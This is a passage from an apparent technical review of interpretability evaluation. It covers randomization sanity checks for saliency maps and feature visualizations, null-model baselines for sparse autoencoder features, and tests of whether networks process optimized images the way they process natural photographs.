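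Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They conclude that the test can show whether scrambling has any effect on a map, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. Tuning a method to score well on the test may just make it noisier.

### Repairs

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) compared scrambling layers from the top down and from the bottom up. Either way, the accuracy of two ImageNet classifiers fell to chance after the first scrambled layer, but the maps changed faster from the bottom up. Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down scrambling, responded clearly to bottom-up scrambling. But both orders end with a fully scrambled network, so the order can't explain maps that still match at that point, as the two X-ray maps did.

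They also proposed two new versions of the test. One, Smooth MPRT, reduces the advantage of noisy methods by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing. As expected, gradient methods did worse. But the largest SSIM gap between methods only fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this kind of noise seems to explain only a small part of it. Averaging can also remove noise that users of the method would see in practice.

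Efficient MPRT avoids comparing the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into 100 bins and computes their entropy, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. The score is

$$\frac{H_{\text{scrambled}} - H_{\text{trained}}}{H_{\text{trained}}}$$

where $H$ is the entropy. If scrambling raises it from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. This is cheap, since it needs only two maps per image, but entropy ignores where the values are. If scrambling moved every important pixel to a different place without changing the values, the score would be zero.

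Hedström and colleagues measured how consistently each version behaved under small and large disturbances, on a scale where 1 is ideal. In most settings, at least one new version beat the original, sometimes clearly (0.740 against 0.600 in one MNIST comparison) and sometimes barely (0.651 against 0.650 in one with VGG-16). The versions ranked the saliency methods very differently, and Efficient MPRT put Guided Backpropagation above the gradient methods. The output of every saliency method they tested changed at least somewhat when they scrambled the network, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no test.

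### What a pass or a fail allows

Passing this test shows that the picture depends on what the network learned, but not that the picture is correct. Suppose a faulty program swaps the two pixels of the toy unit and reports (−1, 3) instead of (3, −1). Its map changes whenever the weights change, so it passes, even though it gives each pixel the other's value. Hedström and colleagues likewise warn that no single metric is enough to judge an explanation's quality.

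A picture fails the test if it looks the same after a researcher scrambles all the network's weights. It would have appeared without training, so it can't support a claim about what the network learned. The claim may still be true. For example, a network trained on MNIST responds to digits even if an untrained network gives the same map. If the researcher scrambled only some of the layers, failing is weaker evidence that the picture doesn't depend on training, because the layers that produced it may not have been scrambled. A picture that fails can still be informative about the architecture.

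If feature visualization produces the same soft clouds for an untrained network as for the trained unit under the same regularizer, the clouds are not evidence that the unit learned to detect clouds. If it produces fur for the trained unit and only clouds for the untrained network, training contributed to the fur, but the unit may still respond to something else in photographs.

### Running the test today

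The simplest design compares the trained network with a fully scrambled one, which avoids the problem of surviving layers. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists this among the common variants, along with scrambling by layer or cumulatively from either end. Partial scrambling can show which layers a pattern depends on. A network trained on shuffled labels is a closer control for class pictures because it has learned from real images, but training one takes much more computation than scrambling.

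The new weights need a sensible scale. Suppose each neuron has 1,000 inputs and the new weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, the value Adebayo and colleagues used for their small convolutional network. If half the activations are zeroed at each layer, the signal shrinks to about 22% of its size per layer, and to less than a millionth after ten layers. In activation maximization, a penalty of fixed strength would then outweigh the unit's activation and leave a grey image. The trained network would appear to pass easily only because the new weights were too small. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer keeps their overall size, but the activations may still differ in scale, so they are worth checking.

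No similarity measure is safe on its own:

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Smooth maps with mostly positive values score high even if their details differ |
| Unsigned rank correlation | Shared zeros and a shared input raise it |
| Signed rank correlation | It can fall to zero while the outline looks the same |
| SSIM | Noise lowers it, and a checkerboard in both maps raises it |
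| HOG similarity | Edges copied from the input can keep it high |

These problems occur in recent work too. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the main method's maps before and after scrambling had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests that almost nothing changed. But their rank correlation was −0.163, and the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 or so expected by chance. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), after the researchers scrambled the last three layers of VGG-16, maps from a version of LRP scored about 0.99 on HOG and 1.00 on rank correlation, but only 0.45 to 0.56 on SSIM. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports unsigned rank correlation and HOG after full scrambling but omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues.

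The checkerboard problem matters particularly for feature visualization. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) found that a checkerboard raised SSIM for one detector, Faster R-CNN, even when the grid had shifted. Across three detectors and 15 images, the result depended more on the detector than on the saliency method. One detector had none of the nonlinear layers that Guided Backpropagation modifies, so for that detector the method computed the plain gradient.

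Comparing each saliency map with the input is also useful. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which studies models of the Earth's weather, does this with five scrambled networks. For each prediction, it shows the scrambled network's map that is most like the trained network's. If both maps closely match the input, we should expect them to resemble each other.

Feature visualizations have no shared input, and two pictures of the same unit may show the same fur in different places, so comparing them pixel by pixel would show a difference. A researcher should therefore first measure how much the trained unit's pictures vary between starting points, then check whether the scrambled network's pictures differ from them by more than that. People who don't know which network made each picture can also choose the one that looks most like a dog. If training made no difference, they would pick the trained unit's picture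 over those from five scrambled networks one time in six, and over those from 19 scrambled networks one time in 20.

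## Choose a baseline for feature-level claims

Passing a randomization test doesn't show that a unit means anything. A researcher might claim that a unit detects fur, that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons, or that most features of a model have a clear meaning. Each claim needs its own baseline, because random networks and arbitrary directions in trained networks also produce convincing pictures and descriptions.

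### Two early warnings

In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) gave the image classifier VGG-19 random weights. They ran a photograph of a monkey through the network, recorded one layer's activations, and changed an image of white noise until its activations matched. This reconstructed the monkey in detail from all 16 convolutional and 5 pooling layers. For one deep layer, 100 optimization steps on the random network gave a better picture than 2,000 on the trained one.

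He et al. also generated textures with a random-weight network by matching the correlations between channels. The results were almost indistinguishable from the original textures, and the trained network did slightly better only on neatly arranged ones. Another team had tried the same thing and got white noise. He et al. suspect this was because that team scaled the contributions of the layers badly. A random baseline can therefore fail just because nobody tuned it, which makes the trained network look better than it should.

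Their own network was not completely random, because for each layer they drew several sets of weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a reference photograph. But networks without this selection also had lower reconstruction errors than the trained VGG. This makes sense because a classifier learns to discard details that don't affect the label. The monkey came from the photograph, so a good reconstruction shows only that the layer preserved it.

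The other warning came from Olah and colleagues, who found that random directions often looked interpretable, though less often than neurons. In that case the network was trained and only the directions were random. A random mix of trained neurons can still respond to fur if a few of those neurons do. The difference in how often the two looked interpretable supports the claim that neurons are somewhat special, but a readable picture of one neuron is weak evidence for that claim. On language models, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports that features from a learned dictionary, as in an SAE, scored higher than both neurons and random directions.

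### Random language models with good scores

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. These read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and convert each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An SAE trained on such a model can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe, so researchers automate the work:

1. They collect the passages that activate a feature most.
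2. A language model reads the passages and writes a description of the feature.
3. The researchers mark tokens in other passages, some of which activate the feature and some of which don't.
4. A language model uses the description to judge which marks are correct.

The score is the chance that the model ranks a correct mark above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score depends on what the model learned. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions:

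| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random, matched in the same way | Random, matched in the same way |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | New random numbers every time a token appears | Trained |

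Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the model had activations at that point, with 32 features active per token. The researchers trained the SAEs on 100 million tokens and scored 100 random features from each. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomized versions did relatively worse. Reconstruction metrics were also broadly similar, except in the control.

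A sample of 100 features can't rule out a modest difference, and the researchers used several random seeds only for the smallest model. Still, the pattern held across many layers and model sizes, so a high average score is poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

A likely reason is that many features in randomized models respond to a single token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". A random network still gives the same token similar activations, so an SAE can learn a feature for it, and "activates on this token" is an easy rule to apply. The descriptions can hide how simple these features are. One feature in a randomized model responded to "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville, but its description was about people or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only the description might have concluded that a random network had a concept of authority.

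A short derivation shows how a random layer can preserve such structure. Suppose the activations are

$$x = Dz + \text{noise}$$

where $z$ lists which of many possible features are present, with most entries zero, and each column of $D$ is one feature's direction. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\,\text{noise}$$

The list $z$ is unchanged and only the directions are new, so an SAE may still be able to find the features. Random nonlinear layers may also add sparse structure. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs could represent data more sparsely after it had passed through a small random network, even when the data was Gaussian noise. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

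They did find a measure that separates the versions better. If $p_i$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $i$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized versions it tended to stay lower. High entropy alone proves little, because the control had high entropy throughout and its features made no sense. But some features of the trained model had both high entropy and a high score, meaning that they responded to many different tokens and a description still predicted which ones. In the randomized versions, scores tended to fall as entropy rose.

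### What SAE researchers replied

In one reply in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter blames the evaluation method and bets that features from random networks are "qualitatively much worse" than those from real language models. In another reply, a commenter points out that single-token features are the easiest to describe automatically, and that the company Anthropic had already tried random weights. For that experiment, reported in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer language model with random weights. They found many single-token features, and others that responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code. They could not make much sense of these other features, and concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone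 would.

These replies are largely right, and the entropy results support them. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find only what a random network also contains. But if the evaluation method is at fault, earlier high scores from it are also weaker evidence than they seemed. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) adds that such scores are hard to interpret because they mix the quality of the written explanation with the interpretability of the feature.

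The right baseline also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that a rare word is already a meaningful unit of text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare or easy to read off the board. Photographs probably fall between text and chess. An untrained image network can easily respond to redness or edges, so a claim about a "red" feature needs a stricter baseline than a claim about a "dog" feature.

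A feature's layer matters for a similar reason. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* analyzes 3.5 million features from five models and finds that single-token features are concentrated in the first layer. A late-layer feature that responds consistently to many different words is therefore better evidence of learning than a first-layer feature that responds only to "papers".

### Randomizing the SAE instead of the model

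A random model is the wrong baseline for a claim about the SAE, for example that it has found the directions a trained model really uses. For that, it makes more sense to keep the trained model and randomize the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction and adds the directions up to rebuild the activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested three restricted versions:

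- Frozen Decoder has random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- Frozen Encoder has random encoder weights, so the SAE can learn only activation thresholds and the decoder.

They trained each version on 500 million tokens. The table gives results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, in the middle of the language model Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 features active at a time. For probing, they chose the single feature that best separated two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how accurately it classified them; guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, they changed feature values so that the model would, for example, place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The editing score averages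 success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts unchanged.

| SAE | Share of variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

They also scored descriptions of 200 features per SAE. GPT-4o-mini used each description to predict which text sequences activated the feature, as half of them did. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. For the Frozen Encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Each of these features is a random direction with a learned threshold, so this result agrees with what Olah and colleagues saw in GoogLeNet.

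Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. No single baseline matched them on every measure, and the summary figures take probing from one baseline and causal editing from another. Across three models and layers, they made 30 comparisons per measure with three seeds each. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, in 21 for probing and in 20 for causal editing. With only three seeds, a nonsignificant difference is also weak evidence that two methods perform equally well.

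The Soft-Frozen Decoder, which did best overall, is also closer to a partly trained SAE than to a random baseline. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so training can raise a direction's similarity to a useful target from 0.02 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have practically no chance of matching an arbitrary true feature exactly, but a partial match can be enough to score well.

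The editing scores need their own baseline. An edit that changes nothing fails on the target fact but leaves every other fact unchanged, so it should score about 0.5. In one run on Llama-3-8B, a Frozen Decoder SAE explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet scored 0.485 for editing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527. The two scores are probably close because neither SAE was much use for editing at that layer.

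The probing results are more worrying. Gemma's SAEs had 73,728 features, and the best of so many will separate two groups of texts fairly well by chance. The same multiple-testing problem made a dead salmon's brain appear active in an fMRI scan. A random SAE of the same size is a better baseline than the usual 0.5 because it shows how well the best feature is likely to do by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also made synthetic activations from 3,200 known features. When the features occurred at realistic frequencies, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. So good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features either.

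For the image model CLIP, they compared trained SAEs with untrained ones by looking at photographs that activated each feature to different degrees. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the untrained ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They reported no scores for this comparison, so it only hints that the problem extends to images.

### A measure that does separate them

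In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) looked at the connections between features instead of their descriptions. They trained two SAEs together, one on the input of a block inside a language model and one on its output. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output feature changes when each input feature changes slightly. With 32 active features on each side, it has at most 1,024 nonzero entries. The training penalized large entries, which favours SAE pairs in which each output feature depends on only a few input features.

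In Pythia-410M, the trained model had substantially fewer large Jacobian entries than the randomized one. Ordinary SAEs also showed a difference, but the penalty widened it. The Jacobian measures only the effect of small changes, but this matters little here, because in 97.7% of the pairs tested, the entry almost exactly predicted the effect of a large change.

The researchers, several of whom also worked on the study by Heap and colleagues, call the finding preliminary. It is good evidence that training creates sparse connections that these SAEs can find. But it doesn't show whether a particular feature means "fur", and the new SAEs scored about the same as ordinary ones on automated interpretability. Farnik and colleagues also found it difficult to interpret strongly connected pairs of features properly.

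### Match the null model to the claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat explanations of networks as statistical estimates and test them against null models. Its opening example uses BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomized. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and tested whether the activations correlated with the sentiment of each review, positive or negative. Many correlations passed p < 0.05 without correction. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

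The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the seed or the sample, or on a missing correction for multiple tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. "This unit detects one thing" is a poor model of a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both cats and cars.
- Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well. If two parts of a network each copy the input, and either copy is enough to produce the output, a test that removes one part at a time can't establish which part is responsible.
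- Mismatch: the researcher measures one thing and claims another, for example by finding that a probe can read sentiment from the activations and reporting that the network computes sentiment.

The BERT example combines estimation error with mismatch. Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations, but the probe would still beat chance, because random layers preserve information about which words a review contains. So the researchers compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 randomized copies. If $B$ is the number of randomized networks and $k$ of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

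$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none was significantly better than the randomized copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the copies. A third test, on Pythia-160M, predicted the locations of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. This fell to about 38% after the embeddings passed through random layers, and the trained model's final layers explained clearly more than 38%. Random guessing would have been a misleading baseline here, because geographic information already in the embeddings would have looked like something the later layers had added.

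*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a family of null models and asks researchers to report which one they used. For a unit that seems to detect fur, the main ones would work like this:

| Null model | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Full randomization | The architecture and the input | Did training contribute anything to the fur response? |
| Block-local reinitialization | All trained weights outside one block | Does the response depend on what this block learned? |
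| Random rotation of the activations | All distances and angles between activations | Is this neuron special, or would a random direction do as well? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network had learned by then | Did the response appear early or late in training? |

A baseline that doesn't match the claim can make a test meaningless. For example, rotation is a useful baseline for claims about single neurons but a bad one for a probe that can use any direction, because the probe can learn the rotated direction and do just as well even if the original result was real. Similarly, a response found in an early checkpoint may still be learned, so its presence there is no reason to call it an artifact.

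Rotating activations or resetting a block takes little compute. Using SAEs on random models takes more, because each random model needs a new SAE. With the formula above, a p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 null models. If each SAE took 12 hours to train on one A100 processor, as in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, training all 20 would take 240 hours.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that judges who don't know where the features came from call 70% of a trained model's features interpretable, and 60% of a fully randomized model's. If we treat the features as independent, the standard error of the difference with $n$ features in each group is

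$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

| Features per group | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 points | −9 to 29 points | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 6 to 14 points | 0.000003 |

With 50 features per group, the data are compatible with both no difference and a large one, so a researcher can't conclude whether training matters. About 350 per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. With 1,000 per group, we can conclude that the trained model's SAE has a higher share of interpretable features than the random model's.

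But this reveals little about any one feature. Suppose some of the trained model's features reflect learning, and the rest are like those of the random model. If judges always find the learned features interpretable, 25% of all features must be learned, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7. Learned features would then make up only 36% of the interpretable ones. If judges find learned features interpretable 80% of the time, half of all features must be learned, and they make up 57% of the interpretable ones. Because of non-identifiability, we can't distinguish these cases from the two rates, however many features the judges examine.

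The interval for 1,000 features may also be too narrow, because all the features in a group come from one SAE. EleutherAI found that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts shared only about 53% of their features. If the share of interpretable features varies between SAEs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval with one SAE per group widens to about −4 to 24 points, which includes zero. Taking 100 features from each of ten SAEs per group would narrow it to about 4 to 16 points without adding any features to judge.

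Other measures have the same problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a standard set of SAE benchmarks, partly by rerunning them on the same SAE with new seeds, and recommended dropping two of them. Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds also needs a baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited training, reconstruction can seem to have converged while the SAEs' directions are hardly more alike than random ones.

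To test a claim about a single feature, a researcher can compare it with the null features. The comparison should use a measure on which single-token features can't easily score well, such as description score among features that respond to many different tokens. If 3 of 1,000 null features do at least as well, the p-value is 4/1,001, or about 0.004. This is fairly strong evidence if the researcher chose the feature beforehand. It is weaker if they found the feature by searching an SAE with 73,728 features, because about 295 of those would do this well even if the trained model's features were no better than the null ones.

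## Check that the network processes the image as it does natural ones

A picture can depend on what a network learned and still mislead, because the network may process it differently from photographs. A unit near the output adds up contributions from many earlier units, so very different combinations of contributions can produce the same activation. Geirhos and colleagues presented a check for this at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

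### How the check works

The check compares activations layer by layer. Suppose a researcher has made a picture for a classifier's "cat" output. For each layer, they measure how similar the activations are for three kinds of pairs:

- two photographs of cats
- a photograph of a cat and a photograph of something else
- a photograph of a cat and the picture

Geirhos and colleagues measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation over all the values in a layer. They then rescaled the result:

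$$\text{score} = \frac{r_{\text{picture}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

A score of 0 means the picture resembles photographs of cats no more than photographs of other things do. A score of 1 means it resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other.

For example, suppose the average correlations in some layer are 0.30 for different classes, 0.42 for the same class and 0.33 for the picture. The score is (0.33 − 0.30)/(0.42 − 0.30) = 0.25. Even unrelated photographs reach 0.30, because nearly all photographs contain edges, smooth areas and backgrounds, so the raw value of 0.33 is less close to 0.42 than it looks.

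The score is unreliable in layers that hardly distinguish the classes. If the same-class correlation were 0.32 instead of 0.42, an error of 0.01 in the picture's correlation would change the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the gap between the same-class and different-class correlations was below 0.01, and smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers. The trend across layers is therefore more reliable than the score of any one layer.

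They studied output units because each one was trained to respond to one known class. Photographs of that class are therefore a fair standard for judging the unit's visualization.

### The result for Inception-V1

Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), with pictures made by Olah and colleagues' method. They chose ten classes at random, made ten pictures for each and compared activations in 138 layers and sublayers, using only photographs that the network classified correctly. They sampled pairs of photographs from different classes because comparing every such pair would have taken about 1,800 years.

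The scores stayed near zero through about the first two thirds of the network and then rose. So in most layers, a picture made for the "cat" output would be about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza is. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

Low scores in the earliest layers matter little, because a useful picture of a cat can have unusual colours and edges. Low scores in the middle layers are more of a problem, because Olah and colleagues had described units there that respond to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should activate the same ones as a photograph of a cat. The rise near the output is limited evidence that the network processes the picture as it does a photograph. The optimizer maximized the output unit directly, so activations in the layers just before it had to become more like those for real cats in at least some respects,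 whatever happened in earlier layers.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations "do not explain how neural networks process natural images". That conclusion is broad for a test of ten classes, one network and one visualization method, and they acknowledge that other networks may give different results. The check is also harder to apply to units inside a network, which don't correspond to a class. A researcher could instead use the photographs that activate the unit most. But unit 55 of layer mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, so its photographs may activate earlier layers in very different ways, which would make the score unstable.

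### Other reasons for a low score

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the visualizations scored low simply because they are unlike the training data. They computed new baselines from two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers are 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. In both sets, the network still processed two photographs of the same class much more similarly than it processed a visualization and an ImageNet photograph, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't seem to explain the low scores.

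A weakness of this control is that both photographs in each pair came from the same unfamiliar dataset, whereas the original check compares a synthetic picture with a photograph. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer control. If drawings also scored near zero in the middle layers, a low score would be weak evidence against a visualization, since a drawing can show what a cat looks like.

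Layout may also lower the score. The largest layer in the comparison has 64 channels on a grid of 112 by 112 positions, or 802,816 values. Photographers tend to put the cat near the centre, but an optimized picture may be full of cat faces. A channel that detects ears could be just as active for both images but in different places, which would reduce the correlation. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much this matters. Layout might also explain part of the score's rise in later layers, where the grid shrinks to 7 by 7.

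### Whether an exaggerated picture can still inform

Activation maximization produces extreme images, so some difference from photographs is expected. But stronger activation alone can't lower the score. If a picture made every unit in a layer four times as active as a photograph did, the rank correlation between the two sets of activations would be 1. The score falls only if the order of the units, from most to least active, differs between the picture and the photograph.

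Such a picture may still be informative. Suppose a "cat" unit adds up the activations of five earlier units:

| Earlier unit | Cat photograph | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Ears | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Eyes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine texture | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **"Cat" unit** | **8** | **20** | **20** |

Both pictures would fail the check, because their rank correlations with the photograph are −0.36 and −0.73. But picture A greatly exaggerates a feature that does contribute to the response to photographs, while picture B shows a texture that contributes nothing. Switching off the earlier units one at a time while the network processes the photograph would reveal this difference. The "cat" unit's activation falls from 8 to 7 without the whisker unit and stays at 8 without the texture unit. A low score is therefore a reason to find out which earlier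 units the picture activates and whether those units also contribute to the response to photographs.

Biologists have long learned from exaggerated stimuli. Certain birds, for example, prefer artificial eggs to their own. If a bird prefers an egg larger than any it could lay, that is good evidence that size affects its choice, even though it would never find such an egg in its nest.

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) studied a model that predicts brain activity from the activations of a video network. They optimized still images for the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds more to faces than to other objects. The best image had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face, though this ratio is only a rough guide because it comes from one photograph. The image had recognizable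 facial features, but Bladon and Bent caution that this doesn't mean the model treats it as a face "in any everyday sense". The published grid overstates how clear the faces usually were, because the researchers replaced one of its five images with the clearest face they had produced.

Neuroscientists can also test such images on real neurons. In a method called an inception loop, they record how neurons respond to photographs, train a network to predict the responses, use it to synthesize images and test them on the same neurons. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes an inception loop experiment that began with 5,100 photographs. According to the review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, neurons' responses to synthesized images have matched the predicted firing rates. So an optimized image can correctly show what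 excites a neuron. But these measurements don't establish that neurons earlier in the pathway respond as they would to a photograph, which is the property the layer check tests in networks.

### Pictures made to resemble natural processing

Some later methods aim to keep the network's activations close to those for real images. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph instead of noise and maximizes

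$$s(x) - \lambda\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_0)\rVert$$

where $s(x)$ is the unit's activation, $x_0$ is the photograph and $h$ gives the activations of a hidden layer. The penalty grows as the hidden layer's response to the new image departs from its response to the photograph. Before each comparison, the program applies the same random crop to both images.

The researchers then ran a version of the check that averaged correlations over all layers. Ordinary visualizations again scored low. With a moderate penalty, the new images were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other, so the researchers call them "supernatural". A much stronger penalty lowered the similarity in later layers, and removing the penalty made the images more like ordinary visualizations.

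A good caricature could score far above 1, although Geirhos and colleagues describe the similarity between same-class photographs as an upper bound. This is because photographs of cats also differ in ways unrelated to cats. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the variation in a layer's activations is common to all photographs of cats, and the rest is independent for each photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of $\rho$, but an image that produced only the common part would have a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with each of them. With $\rho = 0.42$, the image's correlation is about 0.65, and with a different-class correlation of 0.30 its score would be 2.9.

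These high scores are weaker evidence than they would be for another method, because *Feature Accentuation* penalizes departures from a photograph's activations and so partly builds in the similarity. The images can also mislead. When the researchers started from a photograph of an iguana and maximized the "school bus" output, which the photograph strongly inhibited, the image acquired features of a school bus, so a viewer might wrongly infer that the network had detected something like a bus in the iguana. The researchers therefore recommend displaying changes only where a saliency map shows that the original photograph activated the unit.

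VITAL generates visualizations by matching the activation statistics of reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues plotted the second-to-last layer's activations for photographs and visualizations of five dog breeds. The photographs formed five clusters, and VITAL's visualizations fell near the centres of the right ones. Visualizations made with the older Fourier method all fell at one point away from the photographs. This suggests that their activations can differ from those of photographs even close to the network's output, though a two-dimensional plot of this kind can distort distances. VITAL's result is less surprising, since its references were photographs of each breed.

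A picture can also pass the check and still mislead, because the check detects unnatural processing but doesn't identify which part of a natural-looking image matters to the unit. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass because it activates the same units as the photographs, but it wouldn't reveal that the unit ignores the cow. Any real photograph that strongly activates a unit passes almost by definition.

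### What the extremes of a function reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a feature visualization could guarantee if the optimizer worked perfectly. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that maps an image to an activation between 0 and 1. An observer is given the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations, and has to predict the activation for a new image.

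One option is to always guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations, which requires no other information from the pictures. If the lowest activation is 0 and the highest is 1, a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for several broad classes of function, including neural networks and functions that only rise or only fall, no rule based on the extremes can guarantee a smaller error. For any such rule and any function in one of these classes, the class contains another function with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range.

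Two rising functions of a single number show why:

| $x$ | $x^5$ | $1-(1-x)^5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.763 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.969 |
| 0.75 | 0.237 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so perfect feature visualizations of them would be identical. But at $x = 0.5$ one is about 0.03 and the other about 0.97. Any prediction at that point must be wrong by at least 0.47 for one of them, and this minimum error approaches 0.5 with higher powers. Someone who knows only the extremes can't even tell whether the value at 0.5 is closer to the maximum or the minimum. A second theorem extends this weaker result to the same broad classes.

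The proof uses simple functions made of straight lines, such as $2\max(0, x-0.5)$, which is 0 at the midpoint, and $1-2\max(0, 0.5-x)$, which is 1 there. A network with a single hidden neuron can compute either one.

Stronger assumptions about the function may not help much. Even if the function is convex, meaning it never curves downward, no rule can guarantee an error below a quarter of the range. Knowing a limit on how steeply the function can change helps only if the limit is strict. The extremes always determine the whole function if it is constant or a straight line with one input.

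Even for a linear unit with two inputs, the images that maximize and minimize its activation may not determine how it responds to other images. If the only constraint is that pixels stay between 0 and 1, the earlier toy unit with weights (3, −1) and another with weights (1, −3) both have their maximum at the image (1, 0) and their minimum at (0, 1). But after their activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they respond to the all-white image (1, 1) with 0.75 and 0.25. Regularization can sometimes make the pictures more informative. Here, a limit on the image's overall magnitude would remove the ambiguity, because the best pictures would then be proportional to the weights. Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that regularization could make it reliable to predict a linear function's responses from such pictures.
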